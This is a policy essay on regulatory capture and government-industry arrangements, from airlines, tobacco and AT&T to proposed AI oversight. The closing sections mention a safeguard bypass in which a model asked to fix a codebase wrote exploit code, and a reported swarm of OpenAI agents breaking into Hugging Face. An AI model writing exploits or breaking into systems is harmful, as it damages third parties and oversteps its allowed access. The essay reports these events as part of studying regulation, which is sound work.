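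The airlines kept surprisingly little of the money from higher fares. They could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, and many planes flew half-empty. The higher fares paid for the empty seats and for wages that were probably better than an open market would have supported. The Board's control slowed change in prices and business methods much more than in technology, because a faster, more comfortable jet was one of the few ways left to attract a competitor's passengers.

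Congress wrote the 1938 act during the Depression, when "competition was looked upon with suspicion and disfavor", as a later Senate subcommittee put it (quoted in Library of Congress, 2022), so the act's defenders could say that it suited its time. The subcommittee thought it no longer served the public. The Board began to let charter airlines compete and American Airlines discount its fares by up to 45%, and in 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act. Most airlines opposed it at first, but United, the largest, supported it, partly because the Board had given most new routes to its smaller rivals.

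The act phased out the controls over several years. Ellison (1980), in *The Deregulation of the U.S. Airline Passenger Industry*, expected the Board to be gone by 1985, and it was. The Transportation Research Board describes substantial upheaval among the airlines, while passengers generally got lower fares and more service. Braniff stopped flying in 1982, and Eastern and Pan Am in 1991. Four airlines later came to carry most domestic passengers, so open entry did not prevent concentration either.

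Deregulation left federal safety rules in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the model for Amodei's proposed AI agency, still enforces them. The Board's history is a warning about such an agency only if the agency can also limit how many companies may compete or what they may charge.

### Cigarettes

Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes when Congress put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2009. The company had endorsed the bill in 2004. Similar legislation passed the Senate that year and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). Smaller cigarette makers mostly opposed the bill because they thought it would protect Philip Morris's dominance, the Washington Examiner reported in *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Within months after the act passed, R.J.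 Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to block parts of it, including the requirement that the FDA approve any claim that a product carries less risk, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2009) reported.

Several provisions favoured existing products. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval, while most newer ones did. The act banned many flavourings but not menthol. The FDA could not ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine, and the industry received three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Limits on advertising also tend to favour brands smokers already know.

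Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because it would have tended to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. They think the company also wanted a better reputation and some protection from lawsuits. Its internal documents show that it had planned for FDA regulation for more than a decade. In a 1998 legal paper, the company proposed that the government should keep consumers informed of the inherent risks of smoking, which Glantz and colleagues read as an attempt to shift liability.

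The tobacco industry had profited from compromises before. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets, and in exchange the companies got a ban on state and local controls on cigarette advertising. The warnings then gave them a defence in court. In 1970 health campaigners and the companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages in reply, which had been more effective than the advertisements.

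Health groups that supported the 2009 act knew that Philip Morris might benefit. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded that the bill could strengthen the company's position but thought the need for FDA regulation mattered more. Glantz and colleagues acknowledge gains from the act, such as large graphic warnings and the return of power over advertising to the states, but object that the groups struck the bargain in a less favourable political climate and did not reopen it after the 2008 election.

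The law did not obviously give Philip Morris a larger share of the cigarette market, if that was what it hoped for. Philip Morris had 50.9% of retail sales in 2008 and 49.9% in 2009, according to the 2009 *Form 10-K* of its parent company, Altria. Marlboro, its main brand, had 41.9% in 2008 and 39.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Altria Reports Modest Q2 Growth, Raises Low End of EPS* (2026). Altria's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026) puts discount cigarettes at 33.8% of the market and makers outside the three largest companies at 16.0%. In the third quarter, Marlboro shipments fell by 6.4% from a year earlier while Altria's shipments of discount cigarettes rose by 40.5%, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Altria Raises 2026 Earnings Guidance After Third-Quarter Growth* (2026).

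Marlboro might have lost more sales without the law, though nobody can observe what would have happened. Altria, which makes Marlboro, has also kept its profits growing by raising prices as sales shrink. But the approval rules did not stop customers from switching to newer products. Nicotine pouches, a small niche in 2009, made up 59.9% of the American oral tobacco category by the second quarter of 2026. The category grew by about 6% in the first half of that year, while Altria's oral tobacco shipments fell by 8.5% in the second quarter.

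### Websites under Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. The large American internet companies had not asked for it, and they and their trade groups had lobbied to soften it. Members of the European Parliament had proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In March 2019, after Facebook had already paid to comply, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged other countries to adopt similar rules.

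*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation affected the outside suppliers that most websites use to place advertisements, count visitors or host content. Many of these suppliers collect personal data. One week after the law took effect, the more than 27,000 leading websites in the study used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the European Union than before. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%.

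Concentration here means the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. It can rise even when every supplier loses customers. Suppose 800 websites use the leading supplier and 20 use each of ten small ones, so that the leader has 80% of the market and concentration is 0.644. If the leader loses 5% of its websites and each small supplier loses 40%, the leader's share rises to 86% and concentration rises about 16%, to 0.748.

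The rise came mainly from suppliers that used personal data, and from the larger relative shares of suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The law's text did not favour these companies, and its largest fines rise with a company's revenue. But a website could be liable for what its suppliers did with visitors' data, so it had reason to drop the suppliers it knew least about. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the rise did not come from websites asking visitors for consent.

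By the end of 2018 the websites were again using about as many suppliers as before, and the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, though it persisted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. Regulators imposed few large fines in those first months, which may be why websites relaxed. The study counts websites, not revenue, so it can't show whether Google or Facebook earned more. It does show that a law can help leading companies that resisted it, and that the help may fade within seven months.

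### Rules the leaders fought

Writers who want to show that regulation serves big business usually cite the laws regulating railways, meat and airlines. Those laws are famous partly because the industries supported them, or seemed to. A fair sample would also include laws that leading companies fought and bills they defeated, which created no regulator to study.

American carmakers fought safety regulation. Until the mid-1960s they relied on voluntary standards and on rules that varied by state. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused them of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The manufacturers offered to set better standards themselves, then gave way when Congress showed no interest. Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor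 Vehicle Safety Act that year, giving the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. The carmakers kept criminal penalties out of the law.

Carmakers continued to resist particular rules. When the federal government withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in 1981, insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the withdrawal in 1983. The Court wrote in its State Farm opinion that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

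Economists have argued more about whether the act helped drivers than about whether it helped carmakers. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the act did not reduce deaths because drivers in safer cars took more risks. The federal safety agency later credited vehicle safety technology with saving more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. The rules did not protect the established American manufacturers. Imported cars, which had to meet the same standards, rose from about 7% of American sales in 1966 to more than a quarter in 1980, mostly because drivers wanted smaller and cheaper cars.

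The tobacco companies also lost the fight over smoke-free flights, which Congress required in stages from 1988. Glantz and colleagues call this the only unequivocal public health success against the industry in Congress.

*Competitive Effects of State Antitrust Laws* (Schaller, 2025) avoids choosing convenient cases by studying all the antitrust laws that 39 American states adopted in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The laws were meant to weaken dominant companies. The paper compares manufacturing in states that had adopted a law with manufacturing in states that had not, before and after each adoption. The number of factories rose by about 10%, but probably because existing companies opened more of them. Profits did not fall, and the share of income that went to workers dropped by about 4%, or 7% in industries with trusts. Patenting increased. Powerful companies therefore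 seem to have kept their position under laws that their opponents had written, without needing to capture those laws.

### When incumbents gain

| Industry | Leaders' position before the law | What happened to the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1887 | Many backed a federal commission, though historians dispute how strong a one they wanted | Small gains, then refused rate increases after 1906 |
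| Meat, 1906 | Opposed the first bill and backed an amended one | Share of inspected slaughter rose from 60% to 69%, then fell to 58% |
| Airlines, 1938 | Asked for control of entry and fares | No new trunk rival for four decades, then upheaval |
| Cigarettes, 2009 | Philip Morris in favour, most rivals against | Marlboro's share fell from 41.9% to 39.5% by 2026 |
| Websites' suppliers, 2018 | Lobbied to weaken the law | Concentration rose by 17%, mostly for under a year |
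| Cars, 1966 | Opposed a federal law, then gave way | No visible gain in market share |

Only the airlines clearly asked for a central regime before anyone threatened them with one, and even they were responding to a few chaotic years in their industry. The railways faced state laws, the packers faced foreign bans and then Beveridge's bill, and Philip Morris faced lawsuits. Stock prices suggest that investors also preferred federal antitrust law to state enforcement. Schaller cites research by the economic historian Werner Troesken, who found that the shares of trusts fell when states enforced their antitrust laws and rose after members of Congress proposed two federal ones. Federal enforcement was notoriously weak at the time. A company's support for a national regulator may therefore mainly reflect what it expects to face without one.

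How much companies gained depended on what the regulator controlled. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep competitors out, and its protection lasted longest. The Interstate Commerce Commission mainly controlled prices after 1906, and it used that power against the companies it regulated. Meat inspection helped the large packers partly because taxpayers paid for it and partly because the government decided which plants got inspectors. If Beveridge's version had passed, the packers would have lost their subsidy, but the sanitary standards would still have cost their smaller rivals more.

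New technology or new politics eventually ended most of the advantages. Trucks ended the Chicago packers' advantage, and nicotine pouches are ending Altria's. The Board, which had protected the airlines, came out in favour of deregulation in 1976. For a frontier AI developer, though, even brief protection could be valuable. Most of the concentration among websites' suppliers lasted seven months. If prices fall as fast as Ball expects, a rule that held rivals back for that long would cover much of the period in which the developer earns its money.

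## What happened when companies and governments ran a technology together?

In the industries described so far, companies kept running their own businesses while a regulator set limits on them. American companies in telephones, radio, satellites and atomic energy sometimes went further by handing their property to the government, pooling it in a company they owned together, or running plants that the government owned.

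### One telephone system

AT&T controlled the Bell System, which had a monopoly on American telephones until its main patents expired in the 1890s. Thousands of independent companies then started up, and by 1907 they served about as many customers as AT&T. Rival networks usually did not connect, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone in town had to pay for two telephones. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how bankers allied with J.P. Morgan took over AT&T in 1907 and made Theodore Vail its president.

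Vail wanted "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) breaks Vail's argument into four parts. First, a telephone becomes more useful as it reaches more people, so splitting customers between networks makes every telephone less useful. Second, only central control can keep a national network compatible. Third, two networks never really compete, because each offers access to different people. Fourth, since a single company would have no competitors, the government should control its rates and service.

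Accepting public regulation was a large concession for AT&T, which had long opposed it. According to the newspaper article *For Public Control*, financiers had not expected the company's president, Theodore Vail, to tell his shareholders that regulation "ought to stay". But Vail expected protection from competition in return. In AT&T's 1910 annual report, quoted by the Mises Institute, he wrote that aggressive competition and regulation "cannot be had at the same time".

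Vail bought out many competitors and signed connection agreements with smaller companies that weren't direct competitors. Other independents complained to the antitrust authorities. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, was preparing a case for government ownership of the whole system. In December 1913 AT&T settled with a letter now called the Kingsbury Commitment, after the vice president who signed it. The company promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies, and to open its long-distance lines to them.

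The last promise achieved little. An independent company's customer could pay an extra ten cents to call an AT&T customer more than 50 miles away, but the AT&T customer could not call back. Mueller calls the whole commitment "a brief pause on the road to regulated monopoly", because the Justice Department soon let companies swap territories. In western New York, for example, AT&T took Buffalo while the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Janson and Yoo think the commitment slowed mergers more than most historians have recognised, and blame Burleson for much of what came next.

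Many customers also wanted a telephone monopoly. In 1917 Kentucky's voters amended the state constitution by 63% to 37% to allow telephone mergers. Business owners were tired of paying for two telephones, though mergers usually raised rates. Capture is hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since AT&T and much of the public wanted the same thing. The regulators were less responsive to customers who wanted a choice. In 1912 Ohio's utility commission refused to let a new company serve the village of New Washington, even though the company offered lower rates and had the village government's support.

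### Federal control of the wires

In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress let President Woodrow Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems until peace was made. Burleson took charge of them at the end of the month. Historians disagree about whether AT&T welcomed this. According to company legend, Vail told Wilson that he might as well take the telephones since he already had the railways, but Kingsbury later denied that AT&T had supported the takeover. Vail told colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. The president of Western Union reassured him that the government would raise AT&T's rates and find the company new money.

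The Post Office had no experience running telephones, so Burleson left AT&T's managers in place. In December he put a board made up entirely of industry executives in charge of operations. Vail had told him to set whatever compensation he liked, and the contract was generous. The government promised to maintain AT&T's dividend of $8 a share, pay its taxes, keep its equipment in repair and cover its losses from injuries or other claims. It also let AT&T keep charging its local companies a 4.5% fee. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government effectively guaranteed AT&T's earlier rate of return and took on all the risk.

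Burleson also gave AT&T things it had wanted for years. He let telephone companies charge for installation and raised long-distance rates by 20%. Together with higher local rates, these increases came to about $50 million. He told competing companies to merge wherever the public wanted it and the terms were fair, and he approved 34 mergers. Competing exchanges still operated in about 1,450 places, so his orders probably mattered more as a signal that the federal government now favoured one system than for the mergers themselves.

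The system still lost money, because costs rose faster than rates. The government paid AT&T $9.2 million, which Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) puts at 13% of the company's other income for 1919.

Burleson hoped to keep the wires, and in late November 1918, more than two weeks after the fighting stopped, he gave the President a paper arguing that the government should own them. But customers resented the higher rates, state regulators had lost their power to set them, and telephone workers found the government tougher on strikes than their old employers had been. In May 1919 Vail and the head of the independents' association jointly asked Congress to return their property. Congress did so at the end of July, and AT&T kept the installation charge.

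The two sides of the industry lobbied together again for the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which allowed competing telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. AT&T's share of the market reached 80% by 1934. AT&T kept its monopoly until 1 January 1984, when the settlement of the government's 1974 antitrust suit broke up the company.

AT&T's monopoly had mixed effects on technology. Competition had already carried the network almost everywhere. By 1920, 86% of farms in Iowa had a telephone, and the number of exchanges in the country grew by only about 3% over the next decade or so. The independent company in Buffalo had installed automatic switching by 1916, while AT&T did not start to replace its manual switchboards until the 1920s. But AT&T could afford research that no small company would have paid for. In 1924 it created Bell Laboratories, which the History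 of Computer Communications calls the most important corporate research laboratory of its time. Scientists there invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T was much slower to let others build on its network, and until 1968 it generally forbade customers to attach equipment made by anyone else.

### A radio company for the Navy

During the First World War, the US Navy ran most American radio stations, including those of American Marconi, the country's largest radio company and a subsidiary of a British firm. Naval officers did not want to return the stations to a foreign owner. They first asked Congress for a permanent government monopoly, but Congress refused. They then urged General Electric, which made the best long-distance transmitters, not to sell them to the British. In 1919 General Electric bought American Marconi's assets and used them to found the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Foreigners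 could own no more than 20% of RCA's shares, and a naval officer could attend its board meetings.

RCA also resolved a patent deadlock. AT&T owned the patent on the three-element vacuum tube, the part that made modern radio possible, but a court had ruled in 1916 that the tube infringed a Marconi patent. Neither company could make it without the other's permission. The Navy protected manufacturers from patent suits during the war, but the deadlock returned afterward. Between 1919 and 1921, General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to direct its banana ships, agreed to share their patents and became RCA's shareholders. They also agreed that RCA would sell radio sets, General Electric would make 60% of them and Westinghouse 40%, and AT&T would keep telephone service.

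RCA's founders expected the company to earn its money from messages across the oceans and had not planned for broadcasting. Westinghouse opened its Pittsburgh station, KDKA, in November 1920, before it joined the RCA group, and within ten years about 40% of American households owned a radio. The partners soon quarrelled over who had the right to broadcast. AT&T sold its RCA shares in the early 1920s, and in 1926 it sold its stations to RCA. Those stations became part of the National Broadcasting Company.

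RCA also used the patents against other manufacturers. From 1927 it charged them 7.5% of their sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. Like the fixed audit cost described earlier, the minimum took a larger share of sales from smaller companies. It exceeded the 7.5% charge for any company that sold less than about $1.3 million a year, and a company with sales of $500,000 would have paid 20%.

In 1930 the government sued to end the arrangement it had encouraged. Under a consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) in November 1932, General Electric and Westinghouse gave up their RCA shares and board seats. RCA kept the patents, the broadcasting network and its own factories, so it came out stronger and more independent. It also had a large influence on which technology came next. Edwin Armstrong, who patented the clearer-sounding FM radio in 1933, accused RCA of holding FM back while the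 company promoted television. RCA paid his estate $1 million in 1954 to settle his lawsuit.

### A satellite company for the telephone carriers

In July 1962 AT&T paid the American space agency, NASA, to launch Telstar, the first privately owned communications satellite. AT&T wanted the international telephone companies to own the satellite system that would follow. A group of senators wanted the government to own it, since taxpayers had paid for the rockets, and they blocked a compromise bill until the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time in 35 years. The bill, signed in August 1962 as the Communications Satellite Act, created a private company, Comsat, with a monopoly on the American share of international satellite communication.

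Comsat sold $200 million in shares in 1964. The telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, bought half and the public bought the rest. AT&T alone bought 29% of the shares. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the public shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three. The carriers had a large say in a company that might take traffic from the undersea cables they owned. In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that Comsat should normally sell to the carriers and not directly to their customers.

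Satellites needed ground stations in other countries, whose governments mostly ran their own telephone services. In August 1964 Comsat became the American member of Intelsat, an international body that would own the satellites. Members paid for the system in proportion to their expected use. Comsat started with a 61% share and managed the system for everyone. Other members objected, and new agreements in the early 1970s limited any one member's votes and phased out Comsat's role as manager.

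Progress was quick at first. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, less than three years after the law passed, and its network reached around the world by July 1969. AT&T, Comsat's largest shareholder, had proposed dozens of satellites in lower orbits, but Comsat used a few in very high orbits that stay above the same point on Earth, a method that NASA and the manufacturer Hughes had tested. This is some evidence that a separate company can go against its largest shareholder's preferences.

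The partners did not stay long. AT&T sold its shares in Comsat in the early 1970s, when regulators were opening domestic satellite service to competition. Intelsat lasted longer, partly because its members had agreed not to let competing international systems cause it significant economic harm. President Ronald Reagan decided in 1984 that the United States should allow such competitors anyway, and the first, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988. Fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the same years. Lockheed Martin bought Comsat in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The member governments kept a small organisation to make sure the company still served poor and remote countries.

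### Atomic energy

The American atomic bomb project relied on private companies from 1942, but the government owned the plants and paid for everything. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium, and the government promised to cover the company's losses. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave up any patents and insisted on leaving when the war ended. The first bomb test took place in July 1945, less than three years after DuPont accepted the work.

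General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946. In return, the government built the company a research laboratory near its headquarters, where its engineers could learn about reactors at public expense.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of US nuclear fuel and almost complete control of nuclear technology. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract, but they could not own a reactor. Few companies objected, since none had a nuclear business to lose.

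That year the government also proposed international ownership. A panel of five consultants, including executives from General Electric, the chemical company Monsanto and a Bell telephone company, wrote the first version of the plan. They thought inspectors could not police national programmes, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations and for bombs. If an international authority owned all the dangerous plants and uranium mines, anyone else who built one would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the system worked, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. That December the Soviet Union refused to endorse the plan, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

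Nuclear electricity came much more slowly than the bomb. Britain opened a large nuclear power station in 1956, more than a year before the first full-scale American one. Congress had changed the law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies build and own reactors under a licence, although the government owned the fuel until 1964.

Companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because a single accident might bankrupt them, and reactor makers told Congress that they would not continue without protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required the owner of a large reactor to buy $60 million of private insurance and promised up to $500 million from the government for damage beyond that. The Atomic Energy Commission had the awkward job of both promoting nuclear power and judging whether it was safe. After years of complaints that its safety rules were too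 weak, Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1975.

### When companies accepted merger

| Arrangement | Owner | What the companies kept | Pace of technology | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal control of telephones, 1918–19 | Private, with the government in control | Dividends, managers and higher rates | Little time for change | Congress returned the system |
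| AT&T's regulated monopoly, 1921–84 | Private | The market | Strong research, slow opening to outsiders | Antitrust settlement |
| RCA, 1919–32 | Competing companies together | Patents and shares of the market | Very fast growth of broadcasting | Antitrust settlement |
| Comsat and Intelsat, 1962–2001 | Carriers and the public, then many countries | Shares, cables and their customers | Global service in seven years | Competition and privatisation |
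| Atomic energy, 1942–54 | Government | Fees and expertise | Fast for bombs, slow for electricity | Congress let companies own reactors |

War made it hard for companies to refuse a government. President Wilson took over AT&T's telephones by proclamation, and DuPont reluctantly agreed to the army's request to make plutonium. Both companies wanted to leave soon after the fighting ended. Wartime arrangements are therefore weak evidence about what companies would accept in peacetime.

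When AT&T faced the threat of expropriation, it made concessions to keep its property. Vail accepted regulation, and AT&T agreed in the Kingsbury letter to give up Western Union. The company also campaigned publicly against government ownership. Companies that fear nationalisation may therefore ask for a regulator, and a government that threatens to nationalise them may end up with a regulated monopoly.

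A guaranteed return made government control easier for companies to accept. AT&T's contract protected its shareholders, and atomic contractors took almost no financial risk. Utilities accepted reactor licences more readily once the government agreed to pay for the worst accidents.

Competitors also formed partnerships to open markets that none of them could open alone. Radio manufacturers needed each other's patents, and satellite companies needed government rockets and the consent of foreign telephone services. These partnerships weakened once the markets were open. AT&T left RCA within about four years and Comsat within about ten.

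Companies resisted most when a merger put a competitor in charge. In 1918 Burleson ordered the two main American companies with transatlantic telegraph cables, Western Union and Commercial Cable, to operate as one system. Commercial Cable's president, Clarence Mackay, refused. Burleson gave Western Union control of his cables, and when Commercial Cable kept resisting, he removed its officers and directors from management.

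### How far the precedents apply to AI

Researchers and politicians have proposed AI versions of several of these bodies, but each body solved a problem that AI developers may not have. Theodore Vail of AT&T could promise customers that one telephone would reach everyone. People who use different AI models can still write to each other, so a single AI company would not offer them that benefit. AT&T was also many times larger than most of its competitors and could buy them one at a time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all too rich to be bought this way, so any merger would have to be a bargain between near equals, as RCA was.

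RCA's owners needed each other's patents, but several AI developers have trained leading models without a patent pool. The Navy's worry about foreign control of radio is a closer parallel to AI. American officials who fear losing the lead in AI to China might also prefer one national company to several competing ones, but they would have to accept the kind of market power that led the government to sue RCA.

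The carriers joined Comsat because the government controlled the rockets. AI companies can buy chips and build data centres themselves, and they already sell their products abroad. A shortage of electricity or a strict limit on computing power might give governments similar leverage.

Atomic energy is the precedent for the fullest merger of companies and government, and the hardest to repeat. The government paid for the technology and was its only customer, so nobody had to be bought out. Private investors have paid for most of the frontier AI developers' work and would expect compensation. OpenAI and Anthropic also have no other business to return to, as DuPont did with nylon and paint, so they would probably demand much more than the one-dollar fee DuPont accepted.

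## What rules have the leading AI companies asked governments to impose?

AI developers have asked governments for much less central control than the arrangements that produced RCA or the wartime atomic plants. In nearly all their proposals since 2023, each company would keep its own laboratory, and an outside body would check its most capable models. The companies have disagreed with each other, and changed their own positions, on how much power that body should have and whether American states should act while Congress does not.

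### Licences, then a race with China

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits and said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. That same month, Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Both plans came close to central control, because a government could have stopped a company from building a model as well as from selling it.

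Congress created no such agency. The companies then split over SB 1047, a milder Californian bill on catastrophic risks that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. OpenAI opposed it (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*), as did Google and Meta. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, chiefly so that the state would act mostly after a disaster rather than before one. After legislators made some of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

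Dario Amodei later explained his mixed feelings about SB 1047 in a note to the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements would probably direct 95% of compliance effort to things that mattered little and still miss some of the biggest risks. A law is also much harder to revise than a company's own policy.

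After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the largest AI companies moved from asking for regulation to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). That March, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan, with a line from Trump about American dominance on the cover. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval to release new models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI, nearly the opposite of what he had asked for two years earlier.

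By August 2025, OpenAI was more worried about state laws. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It also pressed Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws, which is known as preemption. That effort had failed twice by April 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal law.

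Anthropic asked for transparency laws, supporting California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei writes that nobody yet knew what form AI's dangers would take, so he wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could then use that evidence to write narrower rules.

By June 2026 OpenAI supported the same three laws. OpenAI (2026) described them as a path to a federal framework that should then override state laws on the same risks. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026) explains in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California set the basic disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. If enough states copy one another, their laws amount to a national standard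 that Congress can then adopt.

Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) called this a backup plan that OpenAI adopted as the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticised OpenAI, told Politico that the company's support for mandatory audits in Illinois had pleasantly surprised him. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that wanted Congress to override the states, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. A company that sells the same model in every state has good reason to want uniform rules, as the railways did in the 1880s, whether or not it wants weak ones.

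### The freeze of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls, a branch of law designed for physical goods. This showed developers what they might face without agreed rules. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that could exploit them.

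Anthropic disputed the severity and showed that rivals' less capable models could do the same, but it still had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

If a developer earns most of a model's profits in its first six months on sale, a two-week freeze takes up about 8% of that period. The developer also cannot plan for the freeze, and customers who have built their work around the model lose it without notice. A company might reasonably prefer a known delay before every release to a small chance of a sudden shutdown afterwards, even if the delay is longer.

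Lehane wrote in July that the government was testing models before it had finished writing the rules for the tests. He said companies needed a consistent, repeatable process, and that neither "an undefined federal process nor a patchwork of state laws" would produce one.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan on 14 July, about a month after the freeze. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for review by an industry-funded standards body, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. The rules would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt start-ups and academic projects.

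The freeze probably did more to win support for this plan than to inspire it, since Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the leaders of other laboratories before he published it. Within a day, three rivals had endorsed it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the plan important and said he wanted innovation and choice without "any one model drop that breaks the world". Altman supported it, and Musk called it a thoughtful framework and a good starting point.

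A 30-day review is twice as long as the freeze, so these companies were willing to accept more delay in return for predictability. They may not get that predictability. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave the government's export-control powers intact, and that a determined administration could still act outside the agreed process. The R Street Institute warned after the freeze that officials now had a "standing policy tool" to use against any company that became inconvenient.

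### Amodei's case for blocking and pacing

In his June essay, Amodei argues that transparency was the right request while the dangers were vague, but that they had become definite enough for binding rules. He does not use the freeze as evidence, and relies on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model whose ability to find security flaws convinced him that AI could now disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

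He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could bring about the other three sooner. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

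Amodei also wants limits on the agency. It could act only on the four dangers, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits would have ruled out a freeze with no published procedure, although the June freeze was a response to concern about cyberattacks, one of his four dangers.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Some of Amodei's other requests are hard to reconcile with a general wish to slow change. He worries that medical regulators will be too slow for the drugs AI will help discover. He wants the Food and Drug Administration and its European counterpart, where approval typically takes seven or eight years, to prepare to accept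 AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials. He also asks for tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back competitors outside the reach of any American licensing agency.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide, Axios reported. By then, more than 80% of the company's code was written by Claude, its AI model.

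By September Amodei thought that testing finished models was not enough, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had begun to speed up AI development, so capabilities had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

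He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support because some forms of coordination might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

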